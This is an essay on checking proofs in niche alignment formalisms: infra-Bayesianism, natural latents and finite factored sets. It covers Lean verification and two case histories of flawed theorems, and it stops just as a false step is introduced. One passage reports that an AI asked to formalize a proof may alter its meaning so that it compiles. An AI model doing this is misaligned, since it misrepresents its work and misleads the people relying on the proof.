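# Who can check the proofs in niche alignment formalisms

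## What the formalisms are and what checking a proof involves

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. In the mathematical part of the field, researchers define idealized agents and prove theorems about how they would learn, make decisions or form concepts. Some of this work uses tools from statistics and computer science that many people can read, but some uses frameworks that one or two researchers invented for the purpose, with new definitions and notation. Few people beyond the inventors can follow a proof in these frameworks from start to finish. Infra-Bayesianism, natural latents and finite factored sets are three such frameworks.

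### The three frameworks

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for an agent that cannot include the true environment among its hypotheses. Standard guarantees for Bayesian agents assume that the true environment is included, but the real world is too complicated for that, if only because it contains the agent. Brittany Gelb's introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), gives a simple example of what goes wrong. An agent believes it is watching tosses of a coin with some fixed bias, but the results come in runs of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. Its forecast never settles. At the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome of that run, which won't occur at all in the next one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, which can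 specify the features of the world that the agent understands and leave the rest open. The agent then plans for the worst distribution in the set. They published the theory in 2020 as a series of forum posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa (Diffractor is Appel's user name). Conventional papers followed, including Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025).

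John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents concerns translation between minds. Two agents may make identical predictions about everything they observe and still have quite different internal concepts. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concept is a function of the other's, whatever that other concept is. Their answer is a variable that accounts for all the dependence between several observed things and can also be estimated from each of them alone. Their standard example is temperature in a gas at equilibrium. It can be estimated from any one chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk provides no further information about a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell post most of this work on forums, and the 2025 paper collects the main theorems.

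Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devised finite factored sets to infer the order of events from statistics. Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference can do this in many cases, but it needs a list of variables to start from. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) points out that the results depend heavily on that list, since a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason flawlessly from the wrong variables. He starts instead with a finite set of possible outcomes and considers every way of writing it as a product of independent factors. For instance, four outcomes fit into a two-by-two square in three ways, each with the row and the column as its two factors. He uses such factors to define what it means for one variable to come before another. The theory came out in May 2021 as a talk and a post, followed by a *Finite Factored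 Sets* sequence on the forum LessWrong. The sequence's section of details and proofs is the same text as the paper.

LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, let members comment and vote on posts. Garrabrant's *Finite Factored Sets* post (2021) drew 95 comments. Such comments can be probing, but nobody is assigned to read the proofs, and members can vote without knowing them. At a journal, an editor picks one or more specialists to report on the manuscript before publication, and the author has to satisfy them. Referees miss errors too, but they have accepted the job of reading the proofs. Kosoy and Appel had less formal help. They thank Alex Mennen for feedback on drafts, and Appel invited readers to a group readthrough on a chat server. An outsider cannot tell from this which proofs anyone went through.

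### Four measures of information

Proofs about natural latents express their errors in bits, using four quantities from information theory. One example illustrates most of them. Someone tosses a fair coin and sends the result, X, down a noisy line that reverses it one time in ten. Y is the result that arrives.

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a variable before seeing it. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits.

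Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. On the noisy line, each value of X leaves a 90–10 split for Y, so H(Y|X) is 0.469 bits. It is zero exactly when X determines Y.

Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other. Here it is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Independent variables have zero mutual information.

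Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution Q is from the true distribution P: D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q). If a coin is fair but somebody believes it lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is ½ log₂(0.5/0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.1), or 0.737 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.531 bits, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Wentworth and Lorell measure error with KL divergence throughout. To state that two variables are approximately independent, they compare the true joint distribution with the one that would hold if the variables were exactly independent. For the noisy line, the divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.531 bits, which is again the mutual information. To state that X approximately determines Y, they require H(Y|X) to be small.

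### Two questions about a theorem

Checking a theorem involves checking both that the proof establishes the statement and that the statement matches its description in the surrounding prose. A flawless proof can establish a statement that is weaker than the one described in the introduction, or about something else.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the proof assistant Lean, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right to most people but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution in the two-line version. A true, provable statement that differs from the intended one is a worse error, because a false statement like this one at least has no proof.

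A reader of the infra-Bayesian literature could easily misread what a theorem claims. In learning theory, regret is how far an agent's total reward falls short of some benchmark. For adversarial environments the usual benchmark is the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy use a lower one, the reward that the best action would guarantee in the worst case, because earlier work had shown that the hindsight benchmark can force a regret exponential in the length of an episode. They explain this in a footnote. A reader who missed it could verify every line of the proofs and still believe that Appel and Kosoy had proved a stronger theorem than they did.

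This second question probably matters more in a small framework than in established mathematics, where there are textbooks and hundreds of users who have usually settled such questions. Garrabrant's "time", for example, is a relation between partitions of a set. Readers can reasonably ask whether it deserves the name, but checking the proofs won't answer that.

### Checking without a proof assistant

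People check a theorem by reading the proof line by line, testing the statement numerically, proving it again from scratch, building on it, or having a proof assistant verify it.

The ordinary way to check a proof is to read it line by line. For example, Wentworth and Lorell express "X determines Y" as the claim that Y is independent of an exact copy of itself, given X, which can hold only if X leaves no uncertainty about Y. The error in that claim is the KL divergence of the true distribution of X, Y and the copy Y′ from the product P(x)P(y|x)P(y′|x), and they state that it equals H(Y|X). Since the copy always equals Y, only terms with y′ = y count. For those, the true probability is P(x)P(y|x) and the product is P(x)P(y|x)², so the ratio is 1/P(y|x), and the average of its logarithm is H(Y|X). Someone who has taken a first course in probability can check this in five minutes.

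Reading a whole paper carefully takes days or weeks for someone with graduate-level mathematics. The contents list of Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) shows proofs that run past page 140. Garrabrant gives the one-word proof "Trivial" for four of his first eight propositions, one of which has eleven parts, and a careful reader has to work out those proofs in full. The reader also has to learn the framework first, and Appel warned readers of the 2020 posts that they could not get through the sequence in one sitting. A careful reading settles the first question as well as a human reader can, and also the second if the reader checks the definitions against the prose as well as following the algebra.

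Testing a statement numerically takes much less work than checking its proof, because the tester only needs to understand the statement. Garrabrant's paper has a table of how many factorizations a set of each size has, and its figure of 61 for a set of six elements is easy to confirm by hand. Six elements can fill a grid of two rows and three columns in 720 ways. Reordering the rows and columns, which can be done in 12 ways, doesn't change the factorization, so 60 distinct arrangements remain. The trivial factorization, which has a single factor, brings the total to 61.

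Theorems about approximation take a little more work to test. In an example of Wentworth and Lorell's, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second batch is uncertain about the first median by about 0.058 bits on average. Their theorem, with the errors tracked carefully, implies that someone who knows the true bias instead is uncertain by at most the same amount. The actual figure is roughly 0.04 bits, which is consistent with the theorem, but this tests only one distribution out of infinitely many. Numerical tests can refute a general statement in an afternoon but can't prove it, and they are weakest where counterexamples are rare or the violations tiny. They also give some evidence on the second question, since a definition that yields absurd results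 in small cases is probably not the intended one.

Proving a result again from scratch gives stronger evidence that the statement is true. It doesn't settle whether the original proof was sound, but for most purposes that hardly matters. The second prover has to restate the definitions in terms they trust, which tends to reveal gaps between the formal statement and the prose describing it. The work requires research-level skill and takes days to months. Some of the benefit is lost if the second prover has absorbed the original argument and repeats its mistake.

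Building on a theorem checks it indirectly, because people who use a false result may eventually derive something absurd or fail to make an application work. Appel and Kosoy's paper, for example, improves a bound on regret from Kosoy's earlier work on bandits, problems in which an agent learns by trying options and seeing the rewards. The old bound grows with the square of the dimension of the model class, while the new one grows only linearly. Because the new bound is stronger and was proved by a different method, it is some evidence for the old one, though it would be better evidence if Kosoy had not worked on both. Later work also tests only the parts of a theory that it uses, and it may take years to arrive. If a framework has only a handful of users, outsiders may never do such work.

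### Lean, its kernel and what people still have to read

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. He reports that Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians and that its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

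Lean's users write long proofs with short commands, called tactics, which fill in the individual steps and assemble a complete proof object. The kernel, a small core program, then checks this object against the rules of Lean's logic. A faulty tactic does little harm because the kernel rejects faulty proof objects. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, says this part is kept small and separate so that people can use all of Lean's conveniences without having to trust them.

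The kernel's approval has limits, so The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. In the editor, a double tick appears beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. The tick appears even if the theorem depends on a lemma left unproved with the placeholder "sorry", so the next step is to have Lean print every axiom the theorem uses. Three axioms are standard, and any other needs an explanation. A tool called comparator checks possibly malicious proofs, among which the manual includes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, checks it with the kernel, an independently written checker, or both, and confirms that it proves the statement in the file.

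Kernels can have bugs as well. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a flaw in the kernel. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a short proof of a plain falsehood, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. The exploit also worked against comparator, according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026). The independent checker nanoda did not have this flaw, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes a project to verify Lean's own checker, which found another such bug. Exploiting the July bug took deliberate effort. For an honest proof of an ordinary theorem,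 an undetected kernel error is much less of a worry than a slip in a long proof that two people have read.

Until recently the main obstacle to formalizing proofs was the labour involved. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In 2026 AI systems took over most of the labour, and Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Individual mathematicians now do the same on a smaller scale. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, supplies prompts meant to work for any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond Mathlib. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any professional mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can follow the instructions. Most papers in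 the alignment frameworks would fit the page limit.

People have to answer the second question themselves, by reading the formal statement and every definition it rests on and comparing them with the prose. This may mean reading two lines or a great deal more. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and the definitions behind its statement fill about 5,600 lines. According to the Xena post, its author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups among them. The same post reports that 290 of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 have Lean code, and that in around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily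 have assumed so.

A formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI system asked to translate a proof may change its meaning to make it compile. They found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written argument. The formal theorem still holds, but a gap in the written argument may go unnoticed and mislead people who want to reuse its method.

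Whoever formalizes infra-Bayesianism or factored sets, human or machine, has to write any definition that Mathlib lacks. Only someone who already knows the framework can judge whether that definition is right.

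## Three outside readers rewrite the natural abstraction theorems

Natural latents grew out of Wentworth's earlier attempt to explain why different minds would arrive at the same concepts. His central conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that most physical systems have short high-level summaries, such as the temperature of a gas or the speed of a rotating gear, and that many kinds of mind learn to use the same ones. If AI systems also learn to use them, human concepts should be much easier to find inside those systems.

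From 2020 onwards, Wentworth published the mathematics in a long series of forum posts, mostly as informal statements with sketched proofs. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* he wrote that he would mostly ignore the subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". His two main results were the Telephone theorem and the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan were the first to formalize them fully, about a year and a half after he published them, in *Natural Abstractions*, a review posted in March 2023 with an appendix and a technical PDF.

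Wentworth had already sketched proofs of the Telephone theorem and the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem in reasonable detail. Chan turned the first sketch into a formal proof. Lang did the same for the second and wrote most of the mathematical material, partly as a participant in a training programme for alignment researchers. Jenner wrote most of the post and split the hypothesis into nine claims, so that readers could see which had any mathematical support. All three met Wentworth to confirm that they had understood him, and they sent him a draft. Their work is therefore a close check of his arguments, but not an independent proof of the theorems.

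### The Telephone theorem

Wentworth compared distant parts of the world to the two ends of a line of people playing Telephone, the party game in which each player whispers a message to the next. For example, heat from a toaster reaches a thermometer across the room through many layers of air, and each layer is affected only by the one before it. He argued that over a long enough line, the only information that survives is what the layers pass on almost perfectly, and that human concepts mostly track this information.

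Mathematicians call a sequence X₀, X₁, X₂, … a Markov chain if each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Chan's version of the theorem covers any Markov chain whose variables are either discrete or absolutely continuous, which means that they have a probability density. For every such chain there are functions f₁, f₂, … with two properties:

- fₜ(Xₜ) keeps everything that Xₜ reveals about the original message, so that P(X₀|Xₜ) = P(X₀|fₜ(Xₜ)) for every t.
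- As t grows, fₜ(Xₜ) converges in probability to some random variable f∞. In other words, the chance that the two differ by more than any given margin goes to zero.

We can take fₜ(Xₜ) to be the distribution P(X₀|Xₜ), which is what someone who hears only message t should believe about the original. The first property then follows almost immediately. The proof of the second starts from the fact that the mutual information I(X₀;Xₜ) never increases along the chain, because no player can add information about the original. It can't fall below zero, so it converges to a limit. For any ε > 0, I(X₀;Xₜ) and I(X₀;Xₜ₊ₖ) therefore differ by less than ε once t is large enough. In a Markov chain that difference equals I(X₀;Xₜ|Xₜ₊ₖ), the information about the original that message t adds for someone who already has message t+k. If this is close to zero, the beliefs P(X₀|Xₜ) and P(X₀|Xₜ₊ₖ) must nearly agree.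 The rest of the proof turns near-agreement in KL divergence into convergence in probability.

A second proof confirms the result when X₀ has finitely many possible values. Once Xₜ is known, later messages add no information about X₀, so P(X₀|Xₜ) equals the probability of X₀ given Xₜ and all later messages. As t grows, this probability is conditioned on less and less information. Lévy's downward theorem, a textbook result on such sequences, then gives convergence with probability one. This is slightly stronger than Chan's conclusion, and the proof doesn't use mutual information. The proof is easy, which suggests that the theorem isn't very deep, and one commenter on Wentworth's original post called its mathematics "pretty tautological".

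Wentworth's written proof dealt with the exact case, in which two successive messages carry the same information about the original. Lang's note *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* states this case as a lemma for finite variables: I(M₁;M₀) = I(M₂;M₀) if and only if P(M₀|m₁) = P(M₀|m₂) for all values m₁ and m₂ that can occur together. Wentworth's most precise wording for the limit was in a comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Project Update*, where he wrote that fₙ(Mₙ) equals fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) "with probability 1 in the limit". Most readers would take this to mean that exact equality becomes more and more likely along the chain, which the reviewers point out is false.

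In one of Wentworth's own examples, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent random error of about 1 mm in each cut. The average length in a generation holds all the surviving information about the original. The tenth generation has 1,024 pieces, so its average differs from that of the ninth by a random error with a standard deviation of 1/32 mm. This standard deviation shrinks with every generation, but the chance that two successive averages are exactly equal is always zero. Wentworth gave this point a section in his original post but left it out of his later summary in the project update, and the reviewers suspected that many readers had missed it.

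They also thought it mattered that he had left the functions fₙ unnamed. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary these functions produce. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the theorem still applies and the summary keeps the whole message. But a reader who sees only "some fₙ" can easily imagine a short, interpretable summary like temperature, and Wentworth himself had cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact through a relatively low-dimensional summary.

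### The generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

Someone estimating the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a thousand readings can discard the readings after computing the sample mean and sample variance. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic because it keeps all the information in the data about the unknown parameters. For independent draws from a single distribution, the classical Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem implies that a summary of fixed size can be sufficient for any number of draws only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family. Exponential families have a simple algebraic form and include the normal distribution.

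In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* Wentworth dropped the requirement that the draws be independent and identically distributed. He needed only that each variable interact directly with few others. Lang's version starts with continuous variables X = (X₁, …, Xₙ) and a parameter θ with a prior distribution. The probability of the data is a product of positive factors, P(X|θ) = Π ψᵢ, where each ψᵢ depends on θ and on a small group of the variables. Suppose that a summary G(X) of D numbers, with D much smaller than n, is sufficient for θ. Then, apart from a fairly small set of exceptional factors, the distribution has exponential form:

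P(X|θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp[U(θ) · Σ gᵢ] · h · Π ψᵢ

The sum runs over the ordinary factors and the product over the exceptional ones. U(θ) and each gᵢ are vectors of at most D numbers, and gᵢ depends only on the variables in group i. The function h does not depend on θ, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a thousand instruments measure the same physical constant. The errors of 999 of them are normal and of the same known size, while the last instrument's errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which is not an exponential family when its centre is unknown. Two numbers still suffice to summarize all the data: the sum of the 999 normal readings and the last instrument's reading. A summary of D numbers can include at most D such exceptions unchanged, which is Wentworth's bound when the variables are independent given θ. If each variable has at most k direct neighbours, his bound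 is k²D, or 36D for a circuit built from simple logic gates.

The proof compares every value of θ with a fixed reference value θ₀ by taking the logarithm of P(X|θ)/P(X|θ₀), which turns the product of factors into a sum. By Bayes' rule, the summary and the prior determine the whole sum, so it depends on the data only through D numbers. If the dependence is smooth, changes in the data can move the sum in at most D independent directions. The prover picks at most D variables whose effects span those directions and holds them and their neighbours fixed. Changes in the other variables then move the sum only within those directions, and adding up these changes gives the exponential term. The argument doesn't cover factors that involve the variables held fixed, so those factors are the exceptions.

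Lang's requirement that the factors be positive fixes an error in Wentworth's theorem. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that it omitted the condition that the range of possible data must not depend on the parameter. Observations drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown θ are a counterexample to the theorem as Wentworth had stated it. The largest observation is a sufficient statistic however many there are, but the uniform distribution is not an exponential family. His proof fails here because the logarithm is undefined wherever one of the two probabilities is zero. Requiring every factor to be positive rules this case out.

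Another commenter asked what "dimension" meant, since a long list of numbers can be encoded in a single number, for instance by interleaving their digits. Wentworth replied that he had assumed differentiability in a companion post, *The Additive Summary Equation*, which proves the lemma behind the theorem. Ordinary readers had thus spotted two missing assumptions before any formal review. Lang also extended the result from directed networks of causes and effects to undirected ones, which took little extra work. He left some regularity conditions to clarify, so Jenner and colleagues call their statement "almost formal".

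### The claims that stayed unproved

Wentworth also defined abstraction using redundancy. In a system of many variables, we pick a variable at random, redraw it from its distribution given all the others, and repeat the process many times. Any information about the initial state that remains in the final state must have been present in more than one place, so Wentworth calls it redundant information. He argued that this definition is equivalent to the one behind the Telephone theorem and mathematically cleaner.

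The reviewers could not turn that argument into a proof. They wrote that they weren't quite sure a proof exists, and that the original had little more detail than their own sketch of it. It was unclear in what sense the repeated redrawing converges to a final state. Their appendix lists the missing steps and describes a degenerate case in which the system contains every variable exactly twice. Redrawing one copy while the other stays fixed then always gives the same value, so all the information counts as redundant, including details that nobody would call an abstraction.

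The reviewers learned of two errors from Wentworth himself. He told them that the first theorem in the redundancy post had an incorrect proof sketch and might be false. He had also hoped to use the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem to show that natural abstractions lead to exponential-family distributions, and his 2022 research plan had mentioned a proof. That proof had turned out to be wrong, and he now thought the statement was 80% likely to be false. Lang had therefore carefully proved a theorem whose relevance to abstraction was no longer clear. A reader with only the posts might have spent weeks finding the faulty steps, so asking the author was an efficient check here, though it depends on the author's candour.

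### Soares's complaint

Later that month Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted his own review. He had studied Wentworth's work the year before and questioned him almost nonstop during a trip they took together, which delays extended to about 36 hours. He liked the goal and many of the intuitions, but whenever he looked closely at the technical results, he found them oversold.

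Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market can pass up a sure gain. Soares gave an example in which a trader offers Alice and Bob two deals, one after the other. In the first, Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. In the second, Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. Each deal needs the consent of both people, so Alice rejects the first and Bob rejects the second, although accepting both deals would leave each of them $2 richer. Soares argued that sufficiently capable reasoners would accept both deals and settle up between themselves, or would agree in advance to take such offers. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, but only after Soares moved from an abstract objection to this example.

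Soares did not doubt that the theorem he examined, on redundant information, was true. But when he tried to construct simple cases, he found that it needed infinitely many variables, and that the mutual information in the limit was not the limit of its values in finite systems. He asked how such a theorem could explain the concept of a window when the world contains only finitely many windows. He made a similar complaint about the Telephone theorem. Soares had no objection to physicists' frequent use of equations that fail at infinity but work well in finite approximations, whereas Wentworth's theorems worked only at infinity.

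A chain of single bits is a good test of this complaint. The first player tosses a fair coin, and every player passes the result on, reversing it by mistake one time in a million. After n steps the bit is wrong with probability ½(1 − 0.999998ⁿ), or about 0.001 when n is 1,000. The player then still has about 0.989 bits of information about the toss, which falls to 0.56 after 100,000 steps and 0.013 after a million. In the limit the information is zero, and the belief P(X₀|Xₜ) converges to 50–50. The theorem is correct about this chain, and on Wentworth's reading of the theorem nothing is conserved.

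The same limit holds for a chain that reverses the bit one time in ten, where only 0.008 bits are left after ten steps. A perfect chain conserves the full bit forever, though over the first thousand steps it is almost indistinguishable from the one-in-a-million chain. Nobody can therefore use the theorem to work out whether a message will survive a thousand steps. The reviewers had made the same point with the example of a gear, whose rotation speed is a useful summary for somebody a few feet away but is lost in the noise at the distance of another galaxy.

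The proof does yield a finite statement. The whole chain can lose at most the 1 bit it started with, so no more than 100 steps can lose 0.01 bits or more. At each remaining step, the beliefs before and after differ by less than 0.01 bits of KL divergence on average. The reviewers' appendix sketches an unpublished result of Wentworth's that relies on the same kind of counting. But the finite statement is also weak, because small losses add up. Soares was right about the one-in-a-million chain, where no single step loses more than 0.00003 bits but the information still disappears in the end.

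Soares cared most about what readers could infer from the way Wentworth wrote. When a researcher says that theorems "show" something about the systems around us, colleagues assume that the researcher could trace the English claim back to the mathematics, and Soares could not do so here. He considered a more charitable reading, that Wentworth meant only that the results were suggestive, but Wentworth saw a draft and rejected that reading. Another forum member, who had asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, disagreed with Soares and had never had the impression that the mathematics was robust. That member admitted that this impression came largely from conversations with Wentworth, which most readers of the posts did not have.

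### Wentworth's replies

Wentworth answered the reviewers under their post, one criticism at a time, and accepted more than he disputed.

The reviewers had objected that mutual information ignores how hard it is to decode a message. A good cipher preserves every bit of the text, but someone without the key can't read it, so two minds could have the same information without recognizably sharing a concept. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had worked mainly on this problem for the previous month. He also agreed that the theorems should deal with finite systems rather than infinite limits.

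Wentworth conceded that he had overstated one result. He had written that a claim about low-dimensional summaries of physical systems was "now basically proven", although he noted in the same passage that he had not yet addressed the dimension. The reviewers objected that the dimension was the whole point. Wentworth replied that he had been overexcited, and that physics had led him to assume that whatever survives over long distances would be low-dimensional. He now thought this was arguably not true in general.

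Wentworth disagreed with the reviewers that his definitions depend too much on the choice of variables. In their example, two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. The position of one reveals which side the other is on, so the side is redundant information. That redundancy can vanish if the same system is described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, which strongly favours some ways of dividing the world over others. One reviewer was not convinced, because physicists routinely describe large numbers of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. The dispute is about which definition is appropriate, and no proof in the review bears on that.

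The reviewers also complained that nobody had run major experiments on a hypothesis that Wentworth called mainly empirical. He liked their suggestions and mentioned some simple checks of his own on image-recognition networks. But he said that he ran experiments to find the right answer himself, and that a defensible demonstration for others could come later.

Wentworth defended his informal proofs on similar grounds. He thought academic incentives push people to add whatever formalism will yield a complete proof, even if it fits reality badly, and he preferred to add formality only once he knew the right kind. He expected to replace the infinite limits with finite approximations, so he wrote his sketches at the level of detail he thought would carry over. The reviewer who replied sympathized but thought more precision would have led Wentworth to useful, true results faster. The reviewer also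 had not realized from the posts that Wentworth regarded the results as provisional.

There is some evidence for each side. Lang's work on the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem is an example of what Wentworth feared, since it made rigorous a result that may not matter for abstraction. But Wentworth had wrongly expected his sketches to carry over to the finite case, and he told both the reviewers and Soares that this was harder than he had expected. A serious attempt at a finite statement would probably have revealed the difficulty earlier.

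Two months after the review, Wentworth's *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) proposed a foundation to replace the Telephone theorem. Wentworth and Lorell's later natural latents theorem applies to finitely many variables and has explicit error bounds.

### Which question the critics answered

Jenner, Lang and Chan determined whether the proof of the Telephone theorem establishes its statement, and came close to doing so for the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. They found neither theorem false once it had the right assumptions and a precise notion of convergence. They left the question open for the results on redundancy. The forum assigned no referee to Chan's and Lang's own proofs either, so readers who rely on them are trusting one careful pass by people who had learned the framework for the purpose.

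Both reviews also compared the theorems with Wentworth's descriptions of them, and found the more serious problems there. Soares addressed little besides this comparison. A proof assistant would have forced Wentworth to add the positivity condition and would have rejected the faulty proof about redundancy. It would not have caught the claim about low-dimensional summaries, because that claim appeared only in the prose around the theorem.

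In a later retrospective, one of the three reviewers stood by the criticisms but regretted not making clearer how much more optimistic Wentworth's writing was than their own view. The reviewer also doubted that the post had been very useful, since people were by then discussing natural abstractions much less.

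## A $500 conjecture about natural latents: the proof that failed

By 2025 natural latents came in two versions, a general one and a tidier one that seemed to apply less often. In April of that year Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that the two differ only slightly. Four months later they published their own proof and closed the bounty. About eight weeks after that, two readers who were working through the proof for practice found that one step was false.

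### Two kinds of natural latent

A latent is a variable that somebody adds to a model to explain what they observe. Let X and Y be two observed variables and L a latent. L is a stochastic natural latent with error ε if none of these three quantities exceeds ε:

- I(X;Y|L), the mediation error. This is how much X and Y still reveal about each other to someone who knows L.
- I(L;X|Y), a redundancy error. This is how much X adds about L for someone who already knows Y.
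- I(L;Y|X), the other redundancy error, with X and Y swapped.

A deterministic natural latent must meet the same mediation condition, but H(L|X) and H(L|Y) replace the two redundancy errors, so either observation alone must nearly determine L. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because X cannot add more information about L than the uncertainty that Y leaves.

The reverse is not true. Suppose X is the result of a fair coin toss, Y is a copy of X, and L consists of that result and an unrelated die roll. All three stochastic errors are zero, since the die is independent of both X and Y. But H(L|X) is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, so L is far from deterministic. Dropping the die from L makes it deterministic and keeps all three stochastic errors at zero.

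Noise is usually harder to remove than that. Let X and Y be two batches of 500 flips of the same coin, with unknown bias. The bias is a good stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one, because 500 flips leave an uncertainty of about two percentage points. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from a single batch. But if the rounding is too coarse, mediation gets worse, because each batch then helps predict the other in ways the rounded bias does not capture.

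### The conjecture and the bounty

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that there is a constant C such that whenever X and Y have a stochastic natural latent with error ε, they also have a deterministic one with error at most Cε. They would accept a constant of 2 or 3, and reserved judgement on much larger ones. The bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones, so they ruled out second-order approximations for small ε unless the solver could prove that these applied everywhere.

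They wanted the result because deterministic latents are simpler to reason about, while stochastic ones are easier to find in data. To find a stochastic latent, an analyst can look for three measured variables where knowing any one makes the other two independent, then treat any of the three as the latent.

When all the errors are zero, the conjecture is easy to prove. The proof uses a table with a row for each value of X, a column for each value of Y, and a mark in each cell that can occur. Zero redundancy error means that the distribution of L in a marked cell depends only on the row, and also only on the column, so it stays the same as one moves between marked cells along rows and columns. The marked cells fall into blocks that share no row or column, so X alone determines the block, and so does Y alone. The block label is the deterministic latent. Since X and Y are independent given L,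 they can both determine the block only if L determines it too. L carries no information about X and Y beyond the block, so X and Y are also independent given the block, which means that the block label mediates between them.

This argument fails when small errors are allowed. If every combination of X and Y has even a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, the whole table is a single block, so the block label carries no information.

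The bounty was posted on 21 April 2025. Several readers looked for a rule for how finely to round a latent, but none found a proof.

### The published proof

On 22 August Wentworth and Lorell announced that they had solved the problem themselves, after spending most of the four months on it. Their post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, gives a constant of 9. The proof first makes one of the redundancy errors exactly zero and then removes the remaining noise.

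For the first part, they replace L with a new latent L′, drawn at random from P(L|Y). Since L′ depends on X only through Y, I(L′;X|Y) is zero. Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), posted the day before, had argued that I(L′;Y|X) is at most 9ε. By the same theorem, the mediation error is also at most 9ε, because the three stochastic conditions treat X, Y and L alike, and redrawing L from P(L|Y) produces the same joint distribution as keeping L and redrawing X from P(X|Y).

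The second part considers all latents that are at least as good as L′ on every condition and picks a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that reducing any of its errors would increase another. Wentworth and Lorell set the relevant derivatives to zero and found that if two values of such a latent can both occur with the same value of Y, they imply the same distribution for X. Merging the two values therefore doesn't increase any error. Once all such values have been merged, each value of Y is compatible with only one value of the latent. Y then determines L, so H(L|Y) is zero and H(L|X) equals I(L;Y|X), which is at most 9ε.

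Wentworth told a commenter that the second part depends on the first. Pareto-optimal latents do not generally have this convenient structure, but they do when one redundancy error is exactly zero.

The post said the result would be foundational for basically all their later work on natural latents. Readers congratulated them. One commenter had written a summary for a friend, with an example about foggy mirrors and goose pimples, and said they had read only the recap at the top. Wentworth replied that it was a good example. The exchange shows that the statement was understandable, but it is no evidence about the proof. Another reader reported trying several ways to avoid the Pareto argument, none of which worked.

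### The false step

The error was in the resampling theorem, whose proof has three steps.

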